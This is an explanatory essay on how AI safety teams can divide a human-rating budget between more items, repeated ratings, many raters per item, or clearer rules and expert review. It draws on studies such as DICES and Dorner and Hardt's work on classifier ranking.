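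Voting helps less when raters are nearly always right on some items and close to guessing on others. The theorem also assumes that this variation in difficulty isn't much greater among the items that only the worse classifier gets right.

Even when all these conditions hold, the measured accuracies can be far from the true ones. With raters who are right 70% of the time, a guardrail with a true accuracy of 90% scores 66% on average, and one with 80% scores 62%. Dorner and Hardt therefore make an exception for teams that care more about a classifier's exact accuracy than its rank. If the team knows the raters' accuracy, it can recover the guardrail's true accuracy: (0.66 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.90. Measuring the raters' accuracy requires some labels the team can trust.

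### Comparing models by their average scores

A related argument applies when raters score the outputs of several models. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, prove that a model's average score is most precise when every rating goes to a different item. Two ratings of the same item share that item's difficulty, so the second reduces only the noise from the rater. If items and raters contribute equally to the variance of a rating, rating half as many items twice each makes the variance of the average 1.5 times as large.

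Experiments using real annotators' ratings also support labelling more items once each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) used translations that three experts had each rated, and drew simulated studies from those ratings. Studies with one rating per document ranked the translation systems more consistently than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. However, the raters were experienced professionals, and a ranking can be wrong even if repeated studies reproduce it.

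*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found diminishing returns from additional votes per item in three collections of emotion labels. In one of them, the first additional vote on an item reduced prediction error by 0.583 nats (a logarithmic unit) and the second by 0.221. In all 15 settings tested, spreading a fixed budget across items beat concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. The paper recommends broad coverage of items. Other goals can call for more raters per item, and *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) puts the best number at 40 to 100 for one dataset.

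None of this shows that one rating per output is best for comparing how often two chat models produce harmful outputs. In Dorner and Hardt's setting, a wrong label matters only if the two classifiers disagree about the item, but when raters judge each model's own outputs, every false alarm adds noise to the comparison.

Suppose that 1% of one model's outputs and 2% of the other's are harmful, and that the team can buy 9,000 ratings per model from the raters in the running example. With one rating per output, the raters flag 5.8% and 6.6% of the outputs, and most of those flags are false alarms. The gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance error. With three ratings on each of 3,000 outputs, the majority flags 1.7% and 2.6%, and the gap is about 2.5 standard errors. Majority voting separates the models better here, even if new outputs are free, because it discards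 a lone false alarm. This doesn't contradict Zouhar and colleagues' proof, which is about averages of ratings, not majority votes. At harm rates of 20% and 21%, one rating per output is again the better choice.

### Accuracy when most outputs are safe

Accuracy is also a poor way to choose a guardrail when harmful outputs are rare. If 1% of outputs are harmful, a guardrail that never flags anything is 99% accurate, while one that catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones is 97.9% accurate. Single ratings on a very large set would help the team identify the more accurate guardrail, even though it catches no harmful outputs.

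The team could compare the guardrails on harmful outputs alone and compare their false alarms separately, but it would first have to find the harmful outputs. In ordinary traffic from the running example, raters correctly flag about one harmful output per 118 single ratings, and they wrongly flag almost six harmless ones along with it. Dorner and Hardt assume that new items cost almost nothing, which is far from true of harmful outputs.

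### When a new item costs as much as a rating

Dorner and Hardt name costly unlabelled data as an exception to their advice, but they don't say how costly it has to be. Their Hoeffding bound can supply a rough threshold. Let c be the cost of obtaining an item, measured in ratings. An item rated once costs 1 + c, and an item rated three times costs 3 + c. For raters who are right 70% of the time, the item with three ratings is worth 2.02 items with one. The two options break even when

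2.02 / (3 + c) = 1 / (1 + c),

which gives c ≈ 0.97. So once obtaining an item costs about as much as one rating, three ratings per item become the better purchase. If an item costs more than about 1.9 ratings, five ratings per item do better still.

The threshold depends heavily on the raters. The last column below is for a team that asks a third rater only when the first two disagree.

| Rater accuracy | Value of three ratings, in singly rated items | Break-even item cost, always three ratings | Break-even item cost, third rating only after a split |
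|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.19 | 0.7 ratings | 0.2 ratings |
| 70% | 2.02 | 1.0 ratings | 0.4 ratings |
| 85% | 1.58 | 2.5 ratings | 1.2 ratings |
| 95% | 1.20 | 9.0 ratings | 4.5 ratings |

These figures are approximate because the Hoeffding bound overstates the probability of choosing the wrong classifier, but the exact rate from Cramér's theorem gives similar thresholds. With raters who are 70% accurate, that rate gives a threshold of 0.94 ratings for the guardrails that are right 80% and 90% of the time, and 0.97 for two that are almost equally accurate. If the better guardrail is right whenever the two disagree, the threshold falls to about 0.8.

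A safety team's position above or below the threshold depends on where its items come from. Generating another model reply to an existing prompt costs very little, so the case for single ratings is strong. A prompt written by a specialist, or a long agent run that someone has to set up, can easily cost more than a single rating. The cost of finding a harmful output by searching ordinary traffic is far above every threshold in the table.

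The table's last column goes beyond Dorner and Hardt's theorem, which compares fixed numbers of ratings per item. They mention that asking a third rater after a split might make repeated labelling more competitive, but they don't analyse this strategy. By the proxy, it still does worse than single ratings when items are free, though it starts to do better at a much lower item cost. Policies that use an uncertainty estimate to choose which items to relabel are also outside the theorem, so it doesn't refute the case for them.

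### Why training data are different

Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) asked the same question about training data in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, and found that the answer depends on the classifier, the raters and the budget. They assumed that a test set needs highly accurate labels, a view that Dorner and Hardt reject for rankings.

One study simulated raters on twelve standard datasets and trained a simple linear classifier on each. With raters who were right 55% of the time, relabelling improved the classifier on five datasets, each with 100 or more features per item. A classifier with many features has more ways to fit wrong labels. Decision trees, which can fit almost any pattern, benefited from relabelling in simulated data where linear classifiers did better with single labels.

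Relabelling helped most when raters were roughly 65% to 75% accurate. Very accurate raters leave little to correct, and adding votes from very inaccurate raters improves a label only slowly. Larger budgets favoured single labels. With raters who were 75% accurate, a decision tree did better with relabelled data until the budget reached about 60,000 ratings, and better with single labels after that. With raters who were 55% accurate, single labels became the better choice at about 4,000 ratings.

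Training and testing differ because a classifier learns from its training labels, including the wrong ones. If it memorises a mistake, it will repeat it on similar items. Classifiers being tested are no longer learning, so a wrong label can change their scores but not their behaviour. Those changes tend to cancel out unless the errors favour one classifier.

Later work on training hasn't produced a single rule either. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added controlled errors to the labels of handwritten digits and found that as errors increased, relabelling old examples became more valuable relative to buying new ones. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2021 experiment by Chen, Yu and Bowman in which single labels worked better for fine-tuning language models when the label errors were realistic. Dorner and Hardt also observe that dataset makers commonly buy more ratings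 per item for testing than for training. If the aim of testing is only to rank classifiers and new items are cheap, a team with noisy raters and a small training budget may do better to buy more ratings per item for training than for testing.

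## The case for many raters on every item

Relabelling policies and single labels both treat disagreement between raters as error around a correct answer. Some researchers reject that premise for judgements of harm. They argue that people with different experiences can reasonably disagree about whether a reply is harmful, and that a safety set should record how their answers divide. On this view, the team wants to know each item's *response distribution*, the shares of a rater population that would give each possible answer.

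A majority label hides how many people disagree and who they are. If 5% of people find one reply harmful and 45% find another harmful, a majority vote labels both replies "safe", even if the 45% includes nearly everyone the second reply is about.

Recording the full distribution takes many ratings per output. In the running example, a budget of 30,000 ratings would cover 300 outputs with 100 raters each, and only about three of those outputs would be harmful.

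### The DICES conversations

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents a safety set with many raters for every item. The set, Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety (DICES), contains short conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In one part, DICES-350, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. The other, DICES-990, has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 raters in the United States and India.

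The DICES-350 raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. If a rater answered "yes" to any of them, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater. The median judgement took two minutes, so the whole set took roughly 1,400 hours. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Just over 60% of the remaining 104 raters' judgements were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

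One "yes" is enough to mark a conversation unsafe, so a rater who wrongly ticks "yes" 1% of the time, independently on each question, would call about 15% of safe conversations unsafe. Some of the disagreement in DICES therefore probably comes from carelessness, and Oesterling and colleagues traced some of it to raters who misunderstood the task. Aroyo and colleagues concede that separating sincere differences of belief from noise needs more work.

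### How far the disagreement follows group lines

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which the user proposes to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters.

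A gap this wide between two groups this small would arise by chance about one time in 50, so a few of the 350 conversations would probably show one even if the groups held identical views. The historical explanation is plausible, but evidence that the groups differ has to come from the whole set.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework to Assess (Dis)agreement Among Diverse Rater Groups*, looked for such evidence in DICES-350. One of their measures divides the agreement within a group, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, by the group's agreement with everyone else, measured by a closely related statistic. A ratio above 1 means that members agree with one another more than with outsiders. To test whether a result could be chance, they repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters without changing the ratings, and counted how often a shuffled group gave a more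 extreme value. Unlike a standard test, this accounts for each person having rated all 350 conversations.

They applied seven measures to 20 groups, for 140 tests in total. Thirty-two were significant at the 5% level, more than chance would predict, but only six remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. None of the six concerned age or gender alone. Most concerned White men, whose ratio was 1.26 (0.218 within the group against 0.173 with others). White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" nearly three times out of four, compared with about two times out of three for all raters. The pool included only nine White men, so a replication with more of them would be useful.

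The same results give reason not to treat a demographic group as having a single point of view. Asian women agreed with each other less (0.07) than with everyone else (0.13). Alpha was below 0.25 within every group, so most of the disagreement was between people of the same background.

Homan and colleagues analysed both parts of DICES together, with 252 raters in total. They used a multilevel model, which can account for repeated ratings by the same person and of the same conversation. They found that ethnicity and gender interact, particularly for South Asian and East Asian women, and that the severity of the content affects some groups more than others. Some of their groups were also very small, with only ten Indigenous raters.

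Experts can also differ in a consistent direction. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of AI replies about mental health, one expert gave 92% of the replies a 2 for handling boundaries, while another spread their scores over 3, 4 and 5. The first expert also gave the highest scores for potential harm. The study attributes this to a different clinical framework. That seems plausible, though a rater who gives nearly everything the same score also closely resembles those Aroyo and colleagues removed.

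### How many raters a comparison needs

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) asked in *Forest vs Tree* how to divide a fixed number of ratings between items and raters when the aim is to tell two models apart. They used a simulator because hardly any real sets have enough ratings per item to test the alternatives.

For each simulated item, the program draws a response distribution from a curve that the researchers fitted to a real dataset. It then draws K human ratings from that distribution and K answers from model A, which imitates the human population perfectly. Model B is worse because, in the main results, its answers come from a mixture of 70% the human distribution and 30% a random one. A metric compares each model's answers with the human ratings. The program repeats this 1,000 times, and another 1,000 times with the two models' answers shuffled together so that neither is better.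 The p-value measures how often the shuffled runs produce a gap as large as the one in the unshuffled runs.

The researchers fitted the curve to five sources of data: social media comments rated for toxicity, DICES-350, a set called D3code with ratings of offensiveness from 21 countries, and two questions about job-related tweets. They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with between 1 and 500 raters per item, and used four metrics:

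- *Accuracy* is the share of items on which the model's most common answer matches the most common human one.
- *Total variation* adds up the differences between the model's share and the human share for each answer.
- *Wins* counts the items on which one model has the lower total variation.
- *KL divergence* also compares the full distributions, and penalises a model heavily for almost never giving an answer that people do give.

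The choice of metric matters because two models can have the same accuracy but very different label distributions. If 60% of people call a reply harmful, a model that calls it harmful 65% of the time and one that does so 95% of the time both match the majority. Their total variations from the human distribution, calculated by summing the absolute differences over both labels, are 0.1 and 0.7.

The table gives the smallest budget that separated the models at p ≤ 0.05 and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget. The number of items is the budget divided by the number of raters.

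| Data | Accuracy: ratings | Raters per item | Items | Total variation: ratings | Raters per item | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 120 | 8 |
| DICES-350 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 80 | 6 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,250 | 1,000 | 140 | 7 |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 250 | 40 | 6 |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 5 | 250 | 240 | 1 |

With total variation, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for every dataset, and the best number of raters per item was always far above ten. KL divergence gave similar results on four of the five datasets. With accuracy, one or two raters per item worked best on every dataset except the last, which had twelve possible answers.

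Pandita and colleagues conclude that accounting for disagreement can be cheap, but the last column makes this less reassuring. Six conversations can't cover racism, medical advice and misinformation, let alone everything else a safety set has to test. They suffice in the simulator because model B is worse in the same general way on every item, whereas a real model may be fine on most subjects and bad on one. The 1,000 ratings are therefore a minimum for detecting a fairly large, uniform difference, and a poor guide to how big a safety set should be.

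The best number of raters per item also depends on how one measures reliability. With the same budget of 500 ratings on DICES, the p-value for total variation was lowest with 80 raters per item, but the confidence interval was narrowest with seven.

### When the same people rate many items

The first simulator draws every rating independently, as though a new person judged each item. In practice, one strict rater may affect hundreds of labels. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, a 2026 follow-up by the same team, resamples real raters together with their ratings, so a strict rater stays strict across the set.

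This made differences between models harder to detect. On DICES, when the metric was the average gap between shares, 1,000 ratings were still enough, but the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100. That was the largest number tested, so the optimum may be higher. On the toxicity data, where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, the budget needed for accuracy rose from 500 ratings to 2,500.

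Smaller differences between models take many more ratings to detect. When the team altered 20% of the weaker model's answers instead of 30%, the average gap needed 2,500 ratings on DICES to separate the models, and accuracy did not separate them even with 50,000.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even five to ten responses per item in existing datasets were too few for many common metrics.

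### Why this doesn't refute the case for single labels

Dorner and Hardt's theorem concerns accuracy measured against the majority's answer, and the first study's results mostly agree with it on that measure. Korn and Welty (2026) give the same advice when they summarize the work in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They recommend buying more items to match the majority vote and more raters to capture the range of opinion.

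The follow-up seems to contradict the theorem, because accuracy on DICES did best with 40 raters per item. Part of the reason may be that in its main DICES simulation, one rating per item means that a single person labels the whole set, which is a poor way to label it. But 40 still did best when each item had its own raters, so this can't be the whole explanation. The simulators also differ from the theorem, in which each classifier gives one fixed answer. Both simulators take K answers from each model as well as K ratings from people, so a larger K also makes the models' votes more stable without using any more of the rating budget.

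The simulations also show that a moderate number of raters can be the worst choice. With a budget of 2,500 ratings on the toxicity data, model A had the better total variation in 86% of runs when each item had one rating. This fell to 77% with ten ratings on each of 250 items, then rose to 87% with 250 ratings on each of ten items. With one rating per item, total variation is equivalent to accuracy.

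Even a team that cares about the response distribution may not need many ratings per item, provided that the guardrails it compares give probabilities. Suppose the guardrail gives a probability of harm q, and a share p of people would call the item harmful. Score the guardrail by its squared distance from a single rating, counting "harmful" as 1 and "safe" as 0. The expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

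The second term is the same for every guardrail, so over many items the guardrail whose probabilities are closer to the population's shares gets the lower average score, even though nobody has learned the share for any single item. For an item with p = 0.6, a guardrail that gives 0.6 scores 0.24 on average, and one that gives 0.9 scores 0.33. Because this compares averages, Zouhar and colleagues' argument applies, and it is best to spread the ratings over as many items as possible. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator leaves out models that give probabilities.

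Using single ratings as a shortcut fails for guardrails that only answer yes or no. If 60% of raters call an item harmful, a guardrail that says "harmful" 60% of the time matches a random rater 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while one that always says "harmful" matches 60% of the time. Single ratings would therefore give a higher score to the guardrail that never gives the minority answer.

An item most clearly needs many raters when someone will use the share of its raters who chose a given label, for example to find replies that one group objects to or to apply a cutoff other than one half.

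### Where extra ratings should go

If a team wants to estimate the share of people who would flag each item, the contested items that a relabelling policy should leave until last need the most ratings. After n independent ratings, the standard error of a share p is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest at an even split. With 100 ratings, the standard error is 5 percentage points for an evenly split item and 2.2 points for one that 5% of people would flag.

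If 52% of the population would call an item harmful, showing with 95% confidence that this is a majority takes about 2,400 ratings. Estimating the share to within ten points with the same confidence takes about 96. That is enough to show that people are more or less evenly divided, which is what the team wanted to know.

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* gives the formal rule: send the next query to the item with the largest σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the language-model judge's scores for the item and n is the number of queries already spent on it. Each item ends up with a share of the budget proportional to its variance, and all the estimates become about equally precise. For yes-or-no ratings, σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes.

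Suppose a team has 30,000 ratings to allocate across 600 outputs. People are evenly split on 60 of them, and 5% would flag each of the other 540. If every output gets 50 ratings, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points on the split outputs. Under the variance rule, each split output gets about 185 ratings and each of the others gets 35, which makes the standard error 3.7 points for all of them. This allocation minimises the largest standard error. A team that wanted the smallest average squared error would give each split output 2.3 times as many ratings as each of the others, instead of 5.3 times.

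The rule divides by n, so it would select a 2–1 item for another rating long before one with 600 votes to 400. It therefore doesn't support the entropy policy that Sheng and colleagues warned against.

In practice the variances are unknown, so the method starts by querying every item equally. The researchers tested it on 1,000 prompt–response pairs, drawing from 30 stored scores for each pair. With GPT-4.1 nano scoring helpfulness, the largest error after 50,000 queries was 0.265, against 0.413 for equal allocation. Equal allocation still had an error of 0.291 after 100,000 queries, so the method needed roughly half as many queries for similar accuracy.

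The starting phase took about 20 queries per item, which is affordable with a language model but expensive with human raters. For the 10,000 outputs in the running example, it would take 200,000 ratings. With yes-or-no answers, there is also a 36% chance that none of the first 20 raters flags an item that 5% of people would flag. The item's estimated variance is then zero, and the published formula never selects it again while any other item has a variance above zero. Adding one imaginary yes and one imaginary no to each item's votes would avoid this.

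### Raters who find both answers reasonable

Asking more people doesn't reveal whether an even split comes from two opposed groups or from many people who could have chosen either answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task *indeterminate* when an item can have more than one correct rating. They compare *forced choice*, where the rater must pick one answer, with *response sets*, where the rater can select every answer that seems reasonable.

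Suppose 30% of raters think only "harmful" is reasonable, 30% think only "safe" is, and 40% accept both. If the raters who accept both pick "harmful" one time in five when forced to choose, 38% of the ratings are "harmful". If they pick it four times in five, 62% are. The majority label changes from "safe" to "harmful" without any rater changing their view of the item. A slight change in the wording of the question might be enough to cause this.

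Guerdan and colleagues write the observed shares as O = F(Eθ), where θ describes which sets of answers raters would endorse on careful reflection, E describes their mistakes, and F describes how they choose when forced to pick one answer. Additional forced-choice ratings make O more precise but can't separate the effects of θ, E and F. To separate them, a team has to change how it asks the question, for example by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers seem reasonable. The "unsure" option in DICES partly serves this purpose.

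The distinction affects the choice of automated judge, because a language model may resolve ambiguous cases differently from people. When Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the judge chosen by standard validation performed 34% worse than the judge chosen by their own method.

### Scoring judges where people disagree

A single agreement score can hide large differences between clear and contested items. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), a software engineering study, therefore grouped items by how closely the human raters agreed and scored language-model judges within each group. The items were code summaries, commit messages (short notes explaining a change to a program) and code samples rated for readability. None concerned safety, but the statistical problem is the same.

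The median of several people's ratings is steadier than one person's rating, so it is easier to agree with. This made GPT-4 seem better than people at judging how well the most contested commit messages explained the reason for a change. GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was 0.63, while the human raters' agreement with one another was 0.40. When the researchers compared each person with the median of the others, human agreement rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant.

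Choosing items by their disagreement creates a second bias. Some items look contested only because one rater misjudged them, and that rater then scores badly on those items. A judge that had no part in choosing the items avoids this penalty. To measure the effect, He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place on contested code summaries. The human appeared to beat the other raters by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same items was only 0.26 and 0.30. A safety team that examines its disputed items separately should therefore use one group of raters to find them and another to score the judge.

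Across whole benchmarks, the best judges from the original studies scored below the human baseline. Three newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) did not consistently score higher.

For readers who need one number, He and colleagues propose a score on which random answers get 0 and typical human agreement gets 1. It gives little weight to items on which people agree hardly more than chance. On the "why" question, half of the commit messages were contested, but they received 17% of the weight. This weighting makes sense for ranking judges, but it discards much of the disagreement that the DICES researchers set out to record. Alongside the score, He and colleagues recommend publishing the results for each level of agreement. They also recommend keeping human review for contested items.

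### Turning shares into decisions

A developer eventually has to release a model or hold it back, and a filter has to block a reply or let it through. The distribution of raters' responses doesn't determine either choice. Aroyo and colleagues leave open how the disagreement in DICES should be used in safety decisions.

Guerdan and colleagues propose applying a cutoff to the share of raters who call an item unsafe, and treating the choice of cutoff as a policy decision. The lynching-tree conversation, which 59% of raters called unsafe, is harmful at a cutoff of one half and safe at two thirds. A majority vote also uses a cutoff, fixed at one half before anyone has considered whether that suits the harm in question. A team that keeps the shares can change the cutoff later without buying new ratings.

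Once there is a cutoff, however, the items close to it are uncertain again. An item with 600 votes to 400 is settled if the cutoff is 50%, but not if it is 60%. The team could then use the Beta score from the relabelling literature with the new cutoff in place of one half, and most of the extra ratings would go to items near that cutoff.

A developer could make a release decision without a verdict on each item by setting a limit on the average share of people who object. But this average counts mistaken flags as objections. In the running example, 5.8% of single ratings are flags, although only 1% of the outputs are harmful. The 5.8% is a fair measure of how often people object if raters flagged safe outputs because they objected to them, but it is mostly a count of mistakes if they flagged them in error.

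Someone also has to decide how much each group of raters counts, because the makeup of the pool can change an item's label. If a pool had equal numbers of Black and White raters who judged the lynching-tree conversation as the DICES raters did, 53% would call it unsafe. If one rater in five were Black and the rest White, 43% would. With a cutoff of one half, the conversation would be labelled unsafe by the first pool but not by the second.

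Defenders of the approach can fairly reply that this is true of any set with human labels. A majority label from three raters also depends on who they were, and nobody can check because publishers usually release only the final label. Guerdan and colleagues make the rater population an explicit part of the evaluation. That population might be all users in a region, one demographic group or a set of licensed specialists. If the set includes each rater's background, other people can reweight the answers for a different population. The results would be rough, though, because with 23 raters in a group, a share of 70% has a standard error of almost ten percentage points.

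Reweighting can't settle whether the public is the right authority. In DICES-350, trust and safety experts also labelled every conversation, and their label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30% of conversations, while the reverse happened in only 4%. A lower cutoff might bring the crowd closer to the experts. But if the label should reflect a written policy, and the experts apply that policy more accurately, adding a hundred lay raters would only give a more precise estimate of an opinion the label shouldn't be based on.

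## The case for clarifying the rules or calling an expert

When two raters disagree about a reply, a third rating helps if one of them made a mistake. It helps much less if they interpreted an unclear rule differently, because the third rater also has to guess what the rule means. The fourth way to spend the budget is therefore to work out why the raters disagree before deciding whether to buy more ratings, rewrite the rule or ask an expert.

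*Data Annotation as Measurement* draws on 132 publications and on interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. It lists five sources of labelling problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotators' identities. Problems from different sources can look the same in the finished labels but call for different changes to the annotation process. The main addition to the three causes that Oesterling and colleagues distinguish is impossibility, which could describe an item that lacks the information a rater needs.

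| Why raters disagree | What more votes do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A rater slipped or misread the task | Outvote the mistake, unless most raters share it | Correct, retrain or replace the rater, then re-rate |
| The item lacks something raters need | Add more guesses | Supply the information or remove the item |
| The rule allows two readings | Show which reading is more popular | Rewrite the rule and re-rate every item it affects |
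| Raters hold different values | Measure the division more precisely | Record the division |

### What the wrong remedy costs

Suppose 200 outputs in the running example quote a slur in order to explain it. The policy's writers meant to allow this but didn't say so, and only 40% of raters guess the intended reading. A majority of three raters then gives the intended label on 35% of these outputs. Using nine raters per output takes 1,800 ratings and lowers that share to 27%, leaving about 147 of the 200 labels wrong. If adding one sentence to the policy brings 90% of raters to the intended reading, collecting three new ratings per output takes 600 ratings and leaves about six labels wrong. The team has to discard the old ratings because those raters were answering a different question.

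Calling an expert to fix ordinary slips is wasteful too. Suppose an expert's ruling costs as much as ten ratings. Rulings on all 966 outputs that the first two raters dispute would bring the total to the equivalent of 29,660 ratings, just within the budget. Even if the expert is never wrong, the 27 labels on which both raters made the same mistake stay wrong. Settling the same disputes by extra votes left about 35 wrong labels, so the expert corrects only about eight more, at the cost of almost 6,800 additional ratings. Extra votes work well here because the example assumes all mistakes are random. An expert is better value when many of the disputes are caused by the rule itself.

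### Learning a rater's policy from the ratings

To diagnose a dispute, Oesterling and colleagues infer the rules each rater applied from the ratings alone, using what they call an *annotator policy model*. Asking raters for their reasons adds work, and people are often wrong about how they reached a decision.

They first had a language model list every word or phrase relevant to safety in BeaverTails, a public set of prompts and replies with harm labels. After merging similar entries, they had 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". A second program marks which concepts appear in each item, about ten on average. These marks are meant to record only facts, such as that a reply mentions a weapon, and not whether the mention is harmful.

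For each rater, a simple model then learns which concepts go with an "unsafe" label. One version gives each concept a weight of zero or more and adds the weights up. The other learns rules of the form "unsafe if these two concepts both appear". Both treat an item as safe by default. Comparing two raters' models shows which concepts lead one rater, but not the other, to label items unsafe. As a check, the researchers told a language model to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the method recovered the difference.

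They also had five language models label BeaverTails replies about drugs and weapons. Every pair of models gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the items, so replacing human raters with a single model would hide this kind of dispute without settling it.

The weighted version reproduced 73% to 82% of each language model's labels on BeaverTails and 74% to 79% on WildGuardMix. The paper's summary gives the accuracy as above 80%, which is true for three of the five models on BeaverTails and none on WildGuardMix. On WildGuardMix, the rule-based version missed 38% to 52% of the items that a model had labelled unsafe.

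The policy model mispredicts its rater about one time in five, at least as often as two of the language models disagree, so it is too inaccurate to explain a dispute over a single item. It is more useful for finding a pattern across many items, which a person can then check by reading the items. It also needs a few hundred labels from each rater, so it suits a small regular team better than a large crowd whose members each rate twenty items.

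### What the method found in DICES

Each DICES-350 rater labelled enough items for Oesterling and colleagues to fit a separate policy model to that rater's labels. They compared these models with one fitted to the safety experts' labels and found three ways raters differed from the experts. Some raters judged the whole conversation instead of only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without correcting the user. The third difference concerned replies that asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, which can encourage the user to continue.

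The experts labelled the published example of each pattern "safe", but the researchers treat only the first pattern as a failure by the raters. The policy doesn't specify whether a change of subject or a follow-up question is an adequate response, so the experts' label on those conversations is one reading of an unclear rule.

They also fitted models to the majority label within each demographic group. In one conversation the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters tended to call this unsafe, possibly because it resembled medical advice, while raters with a high-school education or less called it safe.

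To check that such differences were real, Oesterling and colleagues took the items that one group called unsafe and another called safe, and measured how many of them the first group's distinctive rules could account for. The measure doesn't count how often the same rules apply to items on which the groups agree, so a very broad rule could score well. The group findings are therefore best treated as suggestions for what to investigate. The researchers make no causal claim about identity, and they concede that the method shows what raters disagree about but not why. They have not yet tested whether changing a policy in response to these findings makes raters agree more.

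### Correcting raters and rewriting rules

Raters who judge the whole conversation by mistake need a clearer task. WildGuardMix has separate labels for the prompt and the response, and asking for both would let raters record separately that the user wrote something harmful. The team should then replace the affected ratings, since those raters probably made the same mistake on everything they labelled.

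Worked examples may clarify an unclear rule as much as better wording does. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked people whether a self-driving system's planned path was more dangerous than an expert driver's. Three of the project's researchers labelled 151 difficult scenes. Only one knew the full definitions at the start, and the other two gave noisier labels. The gap narrowed substantially after the team added more representative examples to the guidance, and the three reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

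The paper reports no kappa from before the change, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Two annotators from outside the research group were less consistent, but they had not received the same training. The result makes it plausible that examples help, though colleagues on the same project may also come to agree by talking to each other.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety*, gave a language model similar help with classifying images. They tested it on 918 images that an older model had misjudged without a written policy. The newer model missed 87.5% of the unsafe images without a policy and 41.3% with one. Adding four similar examples from a pool of 50 images on which models had disagreed lowered the miss rate to 24.5%, compared with 29.7% when the examples came from a pool of 350 ordinary images.

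Some of this gain came from flagging more readily. The published precision figures imply that false alarms rose from about 11 to about 20 of the 46 safe images. On a second set, whose policy had already been revised repeatedly, the examples added much less, as one would expect if examples mainly make up for gaps in the rules.

Clarifying the rules or calling an expert doesn't resolve a difference in values. The team can instead record how opinion divides, as DICES does, or someone with authority can choose a side.

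Unclear rules and differing values can both contribute to the same disagreement, so rewriting a rule can also mean favouring some raters' values over others'. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a principle that asks a model to encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", words that people understand differently. Higher agreement after a rewrite doesn't show that the raters' values have converged, because some raters may be applying a rule they think is wrong. A team could check this by asking raters, for each affected item, whether the reply breaks the rule and whether they think it should be allowed.

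### How some recent sets settle disputes

For each item in *AURA-Eval*, three people from a pool of six independently labelled how well an agent recognised a risk, what type of action it took and whether the action was safe. They could see the definitions on screen but not the language-model judges' labels. Of the 243 items the researchers kept, 165 had unanimous labels, 67 had a two-to-one majority and 11 had three different labels. Reviewers assigned final labels to the unresolved cases, and the researchers stored these final labels separately from the original ones.

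The researchers dropped another eight items for two reasons. Four contained no clear user request, so nobody could say what the agent should have done. These were impossible to label, and the researchers removed their scenarios from the benchmark as well. The other four had more than one defensible label, so they look like contested items.

*SafeTutors* relies more on discussion. Its annotators began with worked examples, including a borderline one for each category, then labelled a pilot batch and discussed their disagreements. In the main task, undergraduates checked whether each test question was realistic and scientifically sound, and doctoral students checked whether it targeted the intended risk. When two annotators disagreed, they discussed it, and if they still couldn't agree, a senior researcher decided.

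The senior researcher also reviewed 57 of 1,500 items that had passed the first check and failed the second. The researchers removed 21 whose questions didn't target the intended risk, and kept but flagged the other 36, which could fit more than one category. The definitions of the cognitive and metacognitive categories also need work, since 23.4% of the doctoral students' "misaligned" and "borderline" labels involved confusion between the two. But only one doctoral student judged most of the items, and a second judged a 30% sample, so most items could not become disputed at that stage.

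Liu and colleagues automate the process. Three separate calls to one language model rate each generated image. If the ratings differ, each call receives the competing arguments and votes again. If the calls still disagree, three calls to a stronger model decide by majority. Of 392 proposed images, 38 went to the second vote, which settled 27. The stronger model decided the other 11, and its three calls disagreed on only two.

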